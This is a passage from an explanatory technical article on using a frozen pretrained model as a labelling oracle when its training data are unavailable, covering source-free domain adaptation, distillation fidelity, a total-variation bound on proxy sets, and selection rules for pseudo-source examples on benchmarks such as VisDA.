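# Using a frozen pretrained model as a labelling oracle when its training data are unavailable

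## Why a model may have to replace its own training data

A machine-learning model is fitted to data but does not need them to run. It can therefore be shared with other users or stay in service for years without its training data, which may be restricted by privacy rules, belong to someone else or no longer exist. Anyone who wants to train further, and would ordinarily use the original data, then needs a substitute. One option is to keep the old model fixed, run it on other inputs and use those inputs, with the labels it assigns, in place of the missing training set.

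A hospital may receive an X-ray classifier from another hospital without being allowed to see the patients' images it was trained on. *Source‐free domain adaptation for multi‐institutional chest X‐ray images* (Kim, Lee and Cho, 2026) studies roughly this situation. The researchers trained a tuberculosis detector on films from one clinical site, 997 with the disease and 997 without, and adapted it to six other sites without using the original films or any summary statistics of them. Before adaptation, its average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with 1 as perfect) at those sites was 0.343. The researchers then used the detector's own features and scores to label each new site's films and retrained its last layer on those labels, which raised the average to 0.721.

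AUROC, the chance that a random tuberculosis film scores higher than a random normal one, rose only from 0.791 to 0.802. So the detector had already been ranking the films tolerably well, but its cut-off was in the wrong place. The jump in F1 is also somewhat suspect, because the researchers undersampled the test sets to offset the shortage of tuberculosis films, and a detector that flagged every film in an evenly balanced set would already score 0.67. Still, the model had retained much of the ordering in the lost films, though turning that ordering into usable labels was harder.

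The labelled films from the first site are the *source data*, and the model trained on them, kept fixed, is the *source model*. When used to label inputs, it is called a *labelling oracle*, which does not imply that its labels are correct. A *pseudo-label* is a label that comes from a model instead of a person or a measurement. The unlabelled films from the six new sites are *target data*, meaning inputs from the setting where the new model will be used. The *proxy set* consists of inputs chosen to replace the source data, together with the source model's labels for them.

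### How the data go missing

Privacy is the most common reason given in the medical literature for training data being unavailable, though *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) also mentions the cost of storage. *A Comprehensive Survey on Source-free Domain Adaptation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds confidentiality and copyright, and points out that a small device cannot hold a complete source dataset even when nobody objects to sharing it. Federated learning, in which several institutions train one model jointly without exchanging raw data, avoids some of these problems. However, the institutions must take part during development, and a hospital that arrives later gets only the finished model.

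A model's owner may also delete its training data. According to a timeline of court filings on the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), OpenAI used two book collections, Books1 and Books2, to train GPT-3, stopped training on them in late 2021, and deleted both in 2022. After that, presumably not even OpenAI could have repeated the original training. Deletion can also become a legal issue. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reported that in October 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over internal messages about, among other things, its removal of material that came from the shadow library Library Genesis.

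The most common reason now is probably that the developer released the model without ever disclosing its training data. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) had annotators review 2,875 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights. Models with undisclosed training data accounted for 9.8% of downloads in the sample up to 2022 and 43.1% in 2025 (through August). The share for models whose data were both disclosed and available fell from 79.3% to 39.8%. Downloads are a rough measure of use, and the sample covers only about half of them, but sampling is unlikely to explain a change that large.

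Even when a developer releases a model's weights, users may have no access to its training data. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found that training data was among the most opaque topics. Developers of open models tended to disclose more than developers of closed ones, but their scores differed sharply. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points out of 100, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential, averaged 30.

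### Labels, probabilities and the distance between them

A *classifier* assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The standard conversion is the softmax function, which Gou, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation*, write with an extra parameter T, the *temperature*:

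pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i and pᵢ its probability. Suppose an X-ray classifier has three classes, normal, tuberculosis and pneumonia, and gives one film logits of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Raising T to 2 flattens them to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. At T = 20, a setting used in some experiments with synthetic images, they are 0.350, 0.333 and 0.317, nearly uniform but still in the same order.

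The *hard label* for this film is "normal", the most probable class. The *soft label* is the whole distribution, so it also records that tuberculosis was a fairly close runner-up and pneumonia was not. A higher temperature gives the less probable classes more weight in training.

*Prediction entropy* measures how spread out the distribution is:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

With natural logarithms, the example at T = 1 has an entropy of 0.83. For three classes, entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to log 3, about 1.10. Low entropy means the output is confident, but it can still be wrong, as when a film of a tuberculosis patient gets 0.99 for "normal".

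To compare two distributions over the same classes, most of this literature uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The KL divergence is zero when p and q are identical and grows as q puts too little probability where p puts a lot. Let p be the distribution above, and let q be a second model's distribution for the same film, with 0.665 for normal, 0.090 for tuberculosis and 0.245 for pneumonia. The two hard labels agree, but the KL divergence is 0.15 because the second model swaps the probabilities of tuberculosis and pneumonia.

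*Distillation* trains a new model, the *student*, to match the outputs of the fixed model, here called the *teacher*. Both models receive the same inputs, and training adjusts the student to reduce the KL divergence between their outputs. The student can be much smaller than the teacher or have a quite different design. Its *fidelity* is how often it agrees with the teacher after training. This differs from how often it is correct, because a student with perfect fidelity reproduces all of the teacher's mistakes.

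Mistakes become more likely under *domain shift*, a difference between the distributions of source and target data. The tuberculosis study had at least two kinds. The inputs looked different because scanners, bit depths and film markers varied between sites. The mix of classes also differed. Half the films in the source site's training set showed tuberculosis, while one target site had 11.4 normal films for every tuberculosis film.

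### What the user can see of the model

How much of this arithmetic a user can do depends on what the model's owner releases. A user who has the weights, the fitted numbers inside the network, can compute the logits and internal features and can also continue training a copy of the model. Kim and colleagues' retraining needs this kind of access.

Owners have reasons to refuse to release a trained model. In *Prototypical Distillation and Debiased Tuning for Black-box Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Liang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) cite model inversion attacks, which can potentially reconstruct training examples from a released network. A hospital that kept its X-ray films private could in principle leak them by releasing a model trained on them.

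A more guarded owner puts the model behind an interface that accepts an input and returns only the output probabilities. *Cross-Domain Transfer Learning with CoRTe* (2024) studies this setting for image segmentation, where every pixel gets a label. The source model is fixed, and the user must train a lightweight model using only its class probabilities for each pixel and a set of unlabelled target images. The user loses little by not having the logits, since the logarithms of the probabilities equal the logits up to a constant and the user can still apply any temperature, but has no access to the model's internal features.

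The most restrictive services return only the top label. Some slightly less restrictive ones also return its probability. Liang and colleagues then spread the remaining probability evenly over the other classes. The probabilities for the film in the example become 0.665, 0.167 and 0.167, so the difference between those for tuberculosis and pneumonia is lost.

Dropping the confidence value (the top label's probability) as well lowers accuracy with some methods but not others. On Office, a benchmark of pictures of office objects from three sources, Liang and colleagues' method averaged 88.8% accuracy with the top label and its confidence value and 89.1% with the label alone, against 79.3% for the unadapted source model. Two earlier methods, BETA and SEAL, each lost about three percentage points without the confidence value. This may be partly because the newer method also uses how the target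 images cluster, and so relies less on the confidence value.

### What the new training is for

In *source-free domain adaptation*, the user has a source model and unlabelled target data, usually with the same classes, and wants good accuracy on the target data. The six hospital sites were in this position. They already had films to label, and the adapted model did not need to stay as accurate on films from the original site.

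Distilling a model into a smaller one for the same task usually reuses the teacher's training set. If that set is unavailable, the inputs have to come from somewhere else. Frank and Davis (2024), in *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, list as candidates real images from the same domain, real images from other domains, and synthetic images, whether or not they have been optimised to resemble the originals. They cite the image models CLIP and DINOv2 and the GPT family as examples of models whose training data the companies have not released.

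The remaining use is adding a new skill without losing the old ones. Training a network only on new material tends to erase what it could do before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing in old examples counteracts this, but in continual learning, where data arrive in batches, the old batches may no longer be available. A proxy set can replace them, and some methods, such as Learning without Forgetting, use the new task's inputs as the proxy set.

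### Where the idea came from

Historically, the first reason to replace a model's training data was to prevent forgetting. In 1995 the computer scientist Anthony Robins proposed *pseudo-rehearsal*, which requires no old examples. Before a network learns something new, it is given random inputs, and its outputs are recorded. These input-output pairs are then mixed into the new training data. Ans and Rousset, who later built a network with a self-refreshing memory on the same principle, report that the procedure significantly reduced the interference of new learning with old on several sequential tasks.

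Using a trained model to label data also grew out of the need for smaller, faster models. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) wanted to replace large ensembles, groups of models that predict jointly, with single models small and fast enough for a handheld computer or a hearing aid. In their method, model compression, the ensemble labels a large stock of inputs and the small model is trained on the result, usually without significant loss in performance. Training the ensemble had often used all the available data, so they also generated synthetic inputs for it to label.

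Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, also wanted to reduce the computation needed to run models, but they used a different technique from the earlier paper. They trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities at a raised temperature, and their name for this, distillation, is still used. Neither paper was motivated by missing data. People who had lost their data adopted these methods later.

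### The argument for the substitute

Whatever the use, the case for training on a proxy set rests on the same four premises:

1. The source model retains the source labelling. The source data paired inputs with labels in a certain way, and the outputs of the fixed model still follow that pairing.
2. The chosen inputs exercise that labelling. They need *coverage*: between them they have to bring out the source model's input-output behaviour, including every class and the borders between classes. A thousand normal films would reveal very little about how the detector treats tuberculosis.
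3. The source model's labels on those inputs are right enough. An input can exercise the model thoroughly and still get a wrong label, and how many wrong labels are tolerable depends on what the new model is for.
4. The later training needs no more than that. Whatever else the source data contained, such as how common each kind of case was or details that no label records, the new model can do without.

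If all four conditions hold, a model trained on the proxy set should perform about as well for the purpose at hand as one trained on the source data, even though the proxy set approximates the source model's labelling and not the data themselves.

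## What the labelled set approximates

A labelled dataset is a sample from a *joint distribution*, which gives the probability of each input appearing together with each label. We can write the source data's joint distribution as P(x)π(y|x), where P(x) is the probability of input x and π(y|x) is the probability that x has the label y. If 70% of radiologists would give a film one label and 30% would give it another, π for that film is 0.7 for the first label and 0.3 for the second.

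The proxy set is a sample from a different joint distribution, Q(x)f(y|x). Q is the distribution of the inputs the user chose, and f(y|x) is the source model's probability for label y given input x. If the labels are hard, f(y|x) is 1 for the model's top class and 0 for the rest.

Each pair in the set records the frozen model's output for one chosen input. The set therefore samples the model's function, and may or may not resemble the source data. Frank and Davis take this view of distillation, under the name "function matching", to justify heavily distorting the training images. A distorted image may no longer have a true label, but the teacher still produces an output that the student can learn to match.

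### The input gap and the label gap

*Total variation* (TV) measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any single event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. A classifier getting the label wrong is one such event, so if the TV between the proxy set's distribution and the source data's is 0.1, any classifier's error rates on the two differ by at most 10 percentage points.

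Comparing Qf with Pπ directly is awkward, because the inputs and the labels both differ. It is easier to go by way of Pf, the source inputs with the source model's labels, and change one thing at a time. TV obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), so

TV(Qf, Pπ) ≤ TV(Qf, Pf) + TV(Pf, Pπ)

Qf and Pf have the same labeller. Its probabilities sum to one at every input and drop out:

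TV(Qf, Pf) = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)| f(y|x) = TV(Q, P)

Pf and Pπ have the same inputs, so their distance is the average disagreement between the two labellers:

TV(Pf, Pπ) = ½ Σ P(x) |f(y|x) − π(y|x)| = E_P[TV(f, π)]

The sums run over all inputs and labels, and E_P means the average over source inputs. Together these give the bound:

TV(Qf, Pπ) ≤ TV(Q, P) + E_P[TV(f, π)]

TV(Q, P) is the *input gap*, the distance between the chosen inputs and the source inputs. E_P[TV(f, π)] is the *label gap*, the average distance between the model's labels and the source labels on the source inputs.

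Both equalities were already known. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) contains short proofs for distributions that share their inputs or their labeller. In *Structured Credal Learning*, Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026) combine them into a slightly stronger bound. Qπ works as well as Pf as the intermediate distribution, and using it averages the labellers' disagreement over the chosen inputs instead of the source inputs. The bound can therefore use the smaller of the two averages.

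Small input and label gaps are necessary as well as sufficient for a proxy set to resemble the source data. Let D = TV(Qf, Pπ). Ignoring the labels cannot increase the distance between two distributions, so the input gap is at most D. The triangle inequality then bounds the label gap by 2D.

A user without the source data can measure neither gap. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves a bound of the same form for a classifier that moves from a source domain to a target domain. It then replaces the input term, partly because nobody can estimate TV accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. The new term can be estimated by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, but this still requires source inputs, so the bound is more useful here for locating a problem than for certifying a labelled set.

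### A worked example

*When Source-Free Domain Adaptation Meets Learning with Noisy Labels* (Yi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) analyses domain shift with two bell-shaped classes that move together. In a simple one-dimensional version, a test returns a single number x, and the source data contain equally many negative and positive cases. Negative cases follow a normal distribution with mean −1, positive cases follow one with mean +1, and both have standard deviation 1.

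Suppose too that the source model has learned this perfectly. Its probability for "positive" is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), which passes 0.5 at x = 0. It classifies 84.1% of source cases correctly. The other 15.9% are errors caused by the overlap between the classes, so no classifier could do better.

At the target site the instrument reads one unit too high, so the means are 0 and 2. The best cut-off is now 1, but the model still uses 0. It labels 97.7% of the positive cases correctly but only half of the negative cases, so its accuracy falls to 73.9%.

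All of that loss comes from the interval between x = 0 and x = 1, which contains about 24% of the target cases. The model labels all of these cases positive and is wrong on about 72% of them. Its error rate is about 88% just above x = 0.

If the user takes all the target inputs as the proxy set, the input gap is 0.24. With soft labels, the label gap is zero because the model reproduces the source probabilities exactly, so the set's distance from the source data equals the input gap. Hard labels create a label gap of 0.16, from the same 15.9% overlap, so the bound on the distance is 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40. The actual distance is 0.35.

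The label gap is zero here even though the model's top label is wrong for 26% of the target cases, because the gap compares the model with the source labelling and the correct labelling has changed. The same soft labels are therefore flawless for preserving the source task but poor for training a classifier for the new site.

A common precaution is to keep only the inputs on which the model is confident. For this model, a confidence threshold of 0.95 would discard all inputs with |x| < 1.47.

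| Proxy set | Share of target cases kept | Labels right for the target | Labelled positive | Input gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All target cases | 100% | 73.9% | 73.9% | 0.24 |
| Confidence of at least 0.95 | 42% | 92% | 92% | 0.75 |

(The label accuracy and the positive share coincide because the target's negative cases happen to centre on the model's cut-off, so that as many fall on one side as on the other.)

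Filtering makes the labels much more accurate, but it also makes the set much less like the source data. The threshold removes the middle of the range, where about two thirds of the source cases lay. About 92% of the retained points have the same label, although the target classes are equally common. Overall accuracy is 92%, but half of the retained negative cases are labelled wrongly, so the labeller does no better than chance on that class.

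Filtering also removes the evidence about where the border lies. Any cut-off between −1.47 and 1.47, including the old one of 0 and the correct one of 1, fits every hard label in the filtered set. Soft labels are more informative because the log-odds of "positive" equal 2x at every retained point. A student of the right mathematical form could extend that line back to 0 and recover the source model exactly. That student would score 84.1% on the source data despite an input gap of 0.75, so a large gap is a reason for caution but does not mean the student will fail. It is much less certain that a deep network would extend the line in the same way.

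The position of the inputs matters as well as their distance from the source. Venkatesh and colleagues simulated two labellers with borders at −1 and +1 and moved a bell-shaped window of inputs along the line. The input shift stayed at about 0.38 throughout, but the joint distance rose sharply when the window covered the region where the labellers disagreed. In the worked example, a batch of target cases with none between 0 and 1 would make the model look perfectly adapted to the new site.

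### Matching the model and being right

The student adds another possible source of error, because its fidelity to the source model may be low. In the worked example, a student with its cut-off at 0 agrees with the source model on every target case and is 73.9% accurate. With its cut-off at 1, it would agree on only 76% of cases but be 84.1% accurate.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) tested the common, long-standing assumption that distillation produces a close copy of the teacher, using students that saw only the teacher's labels. The assumption held in an easy case. A small network was trained on 200 handwritten digits, reached about 85% accuracy, and was used to label a far larger set of characters. A student with the same architecture, trained on those labels, agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images, including ones the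 teacher got wrong.

When the student was a larger network, ResNet-56, trained on the 100-class image benchmark CIFAR-100, it agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on fewer than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added synthetic images to the training set. The student's accuracy fell as agreement rose, because it had been more accurate than its teacher, which was possible only while it copied the teacher imperfectly. When the teacher was a group of three networks, and so considerably more accurate than any single student, agreement and accuracy rose together.

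One of their experiments resembles the missing-data case. They trained teachers on half of CIFAR-100 and distilled students on either the same half or the unseen half, always with the teacher's labels. Students that received the unseen images matched the teacher more closely but were less accurate. A likely reason is that a teacher's outputs on its own training images are close to the true labels, so reusing those images also gives the student information about the true labels. A proxy set of new inputs lacks this advantage.

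More surprisingly, the students failed to match their teachers largely because ordinary training did not find the right weights. Bigger students and more varied data did not help much. A smaller network, ResNet-20, could have copied its teacher perfectly because the two had the same architecture, but it agreed with the teacher on only 79% of the images it trained on, and on 83% after 5,000 passes through them. Agreement reached nearly 100% when the researchers started the student's weights 37.5% of the way from random values to the teacher's.

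Raw agreement is also easy to misread. Two models that are 75% and 95% accurate must agree on at least 70% of cases, even if they are unrelated. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) therefore compared students with independently trained networks, across more than 4,000 models. The teacher's influence was often tiny. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photo collection, students disagreed with the teacher on 15.1% of test images, against 15.3% for the independently trained networks.

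The influence was larger when the teacher had fitted its training data less closely, with disagreement falling from 19.6% to 13.6%. But distillation also passed on the teacher's errors. Agreement on its wrong answers rose by about 12 percentage points, far more than agreement on its right ones. Some of this difference may be arithmetic, since independent networks already agree on most of the answers that a teacher gets right, which leaves little room for an increase.

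Other recent results give more support for the value of fidelity, especially when data are scarce. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained students on only a fraction as much data as the teacher had. With one tenth of the CIFAR-100 data, students reached 35.4% accuracy when trained on true labels and 60.8% when trained on the teacher's soft labels. With the full dataset, the advantage of soft labels was only 2.1 points. Across dataset sizes, the students that matched the teacher best gained the most, although none matched it perfectly. Hard labels from the same teacher helped less, so part of the benefit came from the probabilities the teacher gave to classes other than its top prediction.

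The link between a student's accuracy and its agreement with the teacher looks weaker in language models. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled models of up to 7 billion parameters and found no significant relation between accuracy and agreement on most of their arithmetic and common-sense benchmarks. On one arithmetic benchmark, MultiArith, the rank correlation was −0.63.

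These findings conflict less than they seem to, because copying the teacher helps where the student alone would do much worse and hurts where it would do better. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) found both effects in classifying sprays of particles from collisions. Distillation reduced the KL divergence between the student's and teacher's probabilities for all 30 teacher–student pairs, by more than half on average. It also removed many more mistakes than it added. But on a group of sprays where a student trained alone did better than the teacher, distillation pulled the student towards the teacher's mistakes.

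We therefore cannot tell from a student's test score how much of the source model the student has kept. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues for treating distillation as a lossy transformation and for reporting the losses that matter to the intended use alongside the score. That seems right for proxy sets, because the user often wants to preserve the source model's behaviour on inputs that no test set covers.

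### Reconstruction, dataset distillation and ordinary pseudo-labelling

*Dataset reconstruction* tries to recover the training examples themselves from a model's weights. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) reports recovering 100 training images from a small network so accurately that they look identical to the originals. The conditions favoured recovery, since the network's last layer had four parameters for every number in the training set and the researchers knew that layer's weights from before training.

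In general, a model's weights do not determine a unique training set. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, studied an attack on simple two-class networks. Training drives such a network's weights towards a weighted sum of gradients, one for each example near the border between the classes. The attack searches for inputs whose weighted gradients add up to the trained weights. If one set of inputs fits, so do others, because one can split an example into two points on either side of it or merge two similar examples into one. If the training examples do not span the whole input space, infinitely many alternative sets fit, some of them arbitrarily far from the real one. An attacker needs outside knowledge, such as the range of valid pixel values, to narrow them down. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) likewise notes that nothing guarantees recovery of the true samples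 when such knowledge is weak.

This ambiguity prevents accurate reconstruction of the training data, but it does not harm a proxy set. The user only needs inputs whose labels show how the model maps inputs to outputs, and these need not be the original training inputs.

*Dataset distillation* (distinct from model distillation) produces a small synthetic dataset. Training on it gives roughly the same result as training on a large real one. The usual methods adjust the synthetic examples until training on them changes a model's weights in the same way as training on the real data. These methods generally need the real data, so somebody has to run them before the data become unavailable.

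In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) had a language model's weights from before and after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) but not the fine-tuning data. They used the fine-tuned model to label passages from Wikipedia, then selected 1,000 that together would move the original weights towards the fine-tuned ones if used for training.

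On AG News, a test of sorting news stories into four topics, a model trained on the selected passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for random passages labelled the same way and 88% for the true data. Selection therefore closed nearly two thirds of the accuracy gap, even though the selected texts were hardly more similar to the true ones than random passages were, with a measured distance of 1.07 instead of 1.11. Results were weaker on two other tasks, with 60% against 88% for the true data on one and 64% against 81% on the other, so inputs unlike the true data are not always good enough.

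In ordinary *pseudo-labelling*, a researcher trains a model on a few hand-labelled examples, uses it to label many more, and trains on both, so the true labels continue to correct the model's mistakes. Much of the distillation literature has the same safeguard, because the usual training objective is a weighted mixture of matching the teacher and matching the true labels. Mason-Williams and colleagues gave the teacher between 10% and 90% of the weight and found that students copied its errors more as that share rose. With a proxy set the share is 100%, because the teacher supplies every label, so published results that mix in true labels probably understate how much the student will copy the teacher's errors.

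Many methods for learning from noisy labels assume that the right label is still the most likely one at every input, so they are not a complete answer. This assumption fails in the strip between 0 and 1, and Yi and colleagues proved that it can fail far more severely.

### What the set cannot restore

The source model's output gives the label probabilities for an input but doesn't show how common that input was in the training data. A model that outputs 1/(1 + e^(−2x)) gives the same probabilities whether the original hospital saw thousands of borderline cases or almost none. Anything in the later training that depends on input frequencies, such as estimating how many borderline cases to expect next year, needs another source for those frequencies.

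*Class proportions* in the source data affect the model's cut-off, which would have been higher if positive cases had been rarer. But a user who sees only the cut-off cannot tell rarity apart from a difference in what the cases looked like. Counting the model's labels does not recover the proportions either. In the worked example, the count gives 74% positive before filtering and 92% after, when the true figure is 50% at both sites. Frank and Davis avoid the problem by setting the proportions themselves. They sample a set number of images for each class that the teacher predicts, repeat images where there are too few, and skip any class that the teacher never predicts. The resulting proportions therefore carry no information about the source.

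Rare cases can be missing or mislabelled with little effect on either gap. If a form of tuberculosis appears in one source film in a thousand and the model confidently calls every such film normal, the error adds at most 0.001 to the label gap. If the user's chosen inputs contain none of these films, that adds at most 0.001 to the input gap. Measured by the bound, the set is still nearly perfect, but a student trained on it will miss every patient with this form of the disease.

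The set also contains no corrections to the model's own errors. Using the same model to label ten times as many target cases would make the estimate of the cut-off at 0 more precise, but would not bring it closer to 1. Students sometimes outperform their teachers, as Stanton and colleagues observed, but the improvement comes from the student's design and training, and a user cannot count on it.

### Two thought experiments

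Suppose first that the labeller is perfect and the inputs are wrong. A user has a source model that reproduces π exactly, but only has inputs with x above 3. The hard labels are all "positive", so a student that answers "positive" to everything fits them without error. On the source data it would be right half the time. The input gap is 0.99, because only about 1% of source cases lay above 3. The labelled inputs are still a proxy set and a faithful sample of the model's function, but they cover only a range where that function barely changes. To improve the set, the user needs inputs from the other side of the border rather than more accurate labels.

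Now suppose the original hospital releases its films without the diagnoses, and the user labels them with a model whose cut-off is at 1 instead of 0. The input gap is zero because the films are the same, but half of the positive cases are now labelled "negative". A student model that learns these labels well will miss half the patients who have the disease. Training it on more films from the same hospital, labelled the same way, would only make it miss them more consistently.

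## Selecting source-like examples from unlabelled target data

A user who wants to adapt a model to a new site already has one supply of inputs for a proxy set, the unlabelled target data. Using all of them brings in many wrong labels, so several research groups have tried to pick out only the target examples that most resemble the source data. Du, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Generation, augmentation, and alignment*, state the idea most directly. Despite the domain shift, they argue, some target images are similar enough to the source images to represent them. They call these images, with the source model's labels, the *pseudo-source domain*. (A journal version of the paper followed in 2024.)

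Ordinary domain adaptation aligns a labelled source set with an unlabelled target set. If the claim holds, a user could apply its methods almost unchanged, using a labelled stand-in for the source set.

Much of the evidence comes from VisDA, a benchmark with 12 classes such as car, truck and knife. It has about 152,000 source images rendered from 3D models and about 55,000 target photographs. The usual score averages the accuracies of the 12 classes, so missing every knife lowers it as much as missing every car, regardless of how many photographs each class has.

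### Why a confident example might resemble the source

The last layer of a neural classifier holds one weight vector for each class. Leaving out a constant that some networks add, the logit for class k is

zₖ = wₖ · f = ‖wₖ‖ ‖f‖ cos θₖ

where f is the vector of features that the network computes for the image, wₖ is the weight vector, and θₖ is the angle between them. Training on the source data pulls the features of each class towards that class's weight vector. The vector therefore works as a rough summary, or *prototype*, of the class, and it survives the loss of the data. If a target image's features land near a prototype, the image is plausibly similar to the source images that landed there.

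Du and colleagues measure this nearness by entropy because they take lower entropy to mean a closer prototype. That is only loosely true, because entropy also depends on the length of f. Doubling the features of the X-ray film with logits 2, 1 and 0 would change the logits to 4, 2 and 0 and lower the entropy from 0.83 to 0.44, but leave the angles to the prototypes unchanged.

A more basic worry is that images near a prototype are typical of their class, while the source data also contained untypical ones. In the one-dimensional example, keeping only confident cases raised the input gap from 0.24 to 0.75. The selected images are probably "source-like" only in the sense that they resemble the easy part of the source data.

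### Three selection rules

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation without Source Data*, first checked whether a model's more confident predictions are still more accurate under domain shift. They took a model trained on artistic images from the 65-class benchmark Office-Home and ran it on clip art of the same classes. They scaled the entropy of each prediction to between 0 and 1 by dividing it by the maximum, log 65. Accuracy was higher where entropy was lower, and predictions with entropy below 0.2 were more accurate than average, but only about 30% of the images met that threshold.

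The researchers thought this was too few to train on, so they used the most confident images to label the others:

1. Group the target images by predicted class and find the lowest entropy in each group.
2. Take the largest of these minimum values as the threshold. Every image at or below it becomes a prototype of its predicted class. (A prototype here is the feature vector of a real image, not a weight vector.)
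3. Measure the cosine similarity between each target image and all the prototypes, average it within each class, and assign the class with the highest average.
4. Discard the image unless even the farthest prototype of that class is closer than the nearest prototype of the runner-up class.

Suppose the lowest entropies are 0.01 for planes, 0.02 for cars and 0.15 for trucks. The threshold is then 0.15, which gives trucks one prototype and may give planes hundreds. Every class that the model predicts for at least one image gets at least one prototype. Averaging in step 3 prevents the larger number of plane prototypes from biasing the labels towards planes, but every "truck" label still depends on a single photograph.

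The new model starts as a copy of the source model, with two output layers. One learns the frozen source model's labels for all the target images, and the other learns labels derived from the prototypes. Training gradually shifts emphasis from the first layer to the second. The method reselects the prototypes every 100 training steps using the partly adapted model, so only the first selection relies on the source model alone.

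On VisDA, accuracy rose from 64.5% to 76.7%, or to 73.9% without step 4. Training only on the source model's labels gave 68.1%, and training only on the prototype labels gave 74.4%. Knives account for nearly two thirds of the difference between those last two. The unadapted model recognised 30.3% of knives, the model trained on source labels 43.9%, and the one trained on prototype labels 91.3%. Presumably the few photographs that the source model confidently called knives were mostly real knives, and the other knives could be found from them. However, Kim, Hong and colleagues did not test randomly chosen prototypes, so their results do not show how much the entropy rule contributed.

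In each training batch, Du and colleagues rank the images within each predicted class by the frozen source model's entropy and keep the 10% with the lowest entropy as a pseudo-source domain. A VisDA batch has 128 images, or about 11 per class, so the pseudo-source domain has roughly one image per class.

To enlarge it they use *mixup*, which blends pairs of images and their labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ,  ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

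With λ = 0.7, overlaying a car image and a truck image produces one image labelled "70% car, 30% truck". A second network, the *domain discriminator*, then learns to tell the features of the enlarged set from those of the remaining 90% of target images, while the main network learns to produce features that the discriminator cannot tell apart. If the selected images represent the source, making the rest indistinguishable from them should also bring the target data closer to the source.

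Du and colleagues select a tenth of each predicted class, which preserves the predicted class proportions, although they describe the selection as class-balanced. If the source model seldom predicts "knife", the pseudo-source domain will contain few knives.

*ProxyMix* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by selecting, for each class, the N target images whose features make the smallest angle with that class's weight vector. It gives these images that class as their label even if the model's top prediction was different, so a class gets N images even if the model never predicts it. On VisDA, N is 50 and the whole proxy set is 600 images, about 1% of the target data.

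Training also uses the rest of the target data. Each remaining image gets a soft label averaged from the predictions for its five nearest neighbours, and mixup blends these images with the proxy set and with one another. Before averaging, the researchers adjust the predictions to favour classes that the model rarely predicts. They square each probability, divide it by the total probability that the class receives in the batch, and rescale. If those totals are 30 for cars and 5 for trucks, a prediction of 60% car and 40% truck becomes 27% car and 73% truck.

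### What the ablations compare

An *ablation* removes or replaces one part of a method to measure what that part contributes. Du and colleagues replaced their selection rule with random selection, as did Ding, Sheng and colleagues. The two sets of results look contradictory at first.

| Method | How it chooses the images | Class proportions | Amount chosen | VisDA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
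| Du and colleagues | Lowest entropy | As predicted | 10% | 84.1% |
| Du and colleagues | Random | As predicted | 10% | 83.6% |
| Ding, Sheng and colleagues | Nearest to weight vectors | Equal | 600 images | 85.7% |
| Ding, Sheng and colleagues | Random | Roughly equal | 600 images | 81.9% |
| Ding, Sheng and colleagues | Lowest entropy | As predicted | A variable share of each class | 72.6% |

In Du and colleagues' comparison, both rules take the same share of each predicted class, so the two sets differ only in the model's confidence. Selecting by confidence adds half a point, though the VisDA figures have no error bars. Mixup adds 0.7 points and the domain discriminator adds 1.1. The selection rule can make little difference here because the other 90% of the images also get labels and contribute to training. Du and colleagues suggest that aligning any part of the target data with the rest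 reduces the variation within the target data. That is reasonable, but it means that most of the method's benefit does not depend on the selected images resembling the source.

In the *ProxyMix* comparison, the randomly selected set has less confident predictions than the entropy-selected set, but it is also much smaller and far better balanced across predicted classes. The random rule draws 50 images from each predicted class and tops up from other classes where there are too few. The entropy rule calculates the fraction of all target images that have below-average entropy, then takes that fraction of each predicted class, starting with the lowest entropy. If the fraction were one half, the entropy set would contain nearly 28,000 photographs, against 600 for each of the other two rules.

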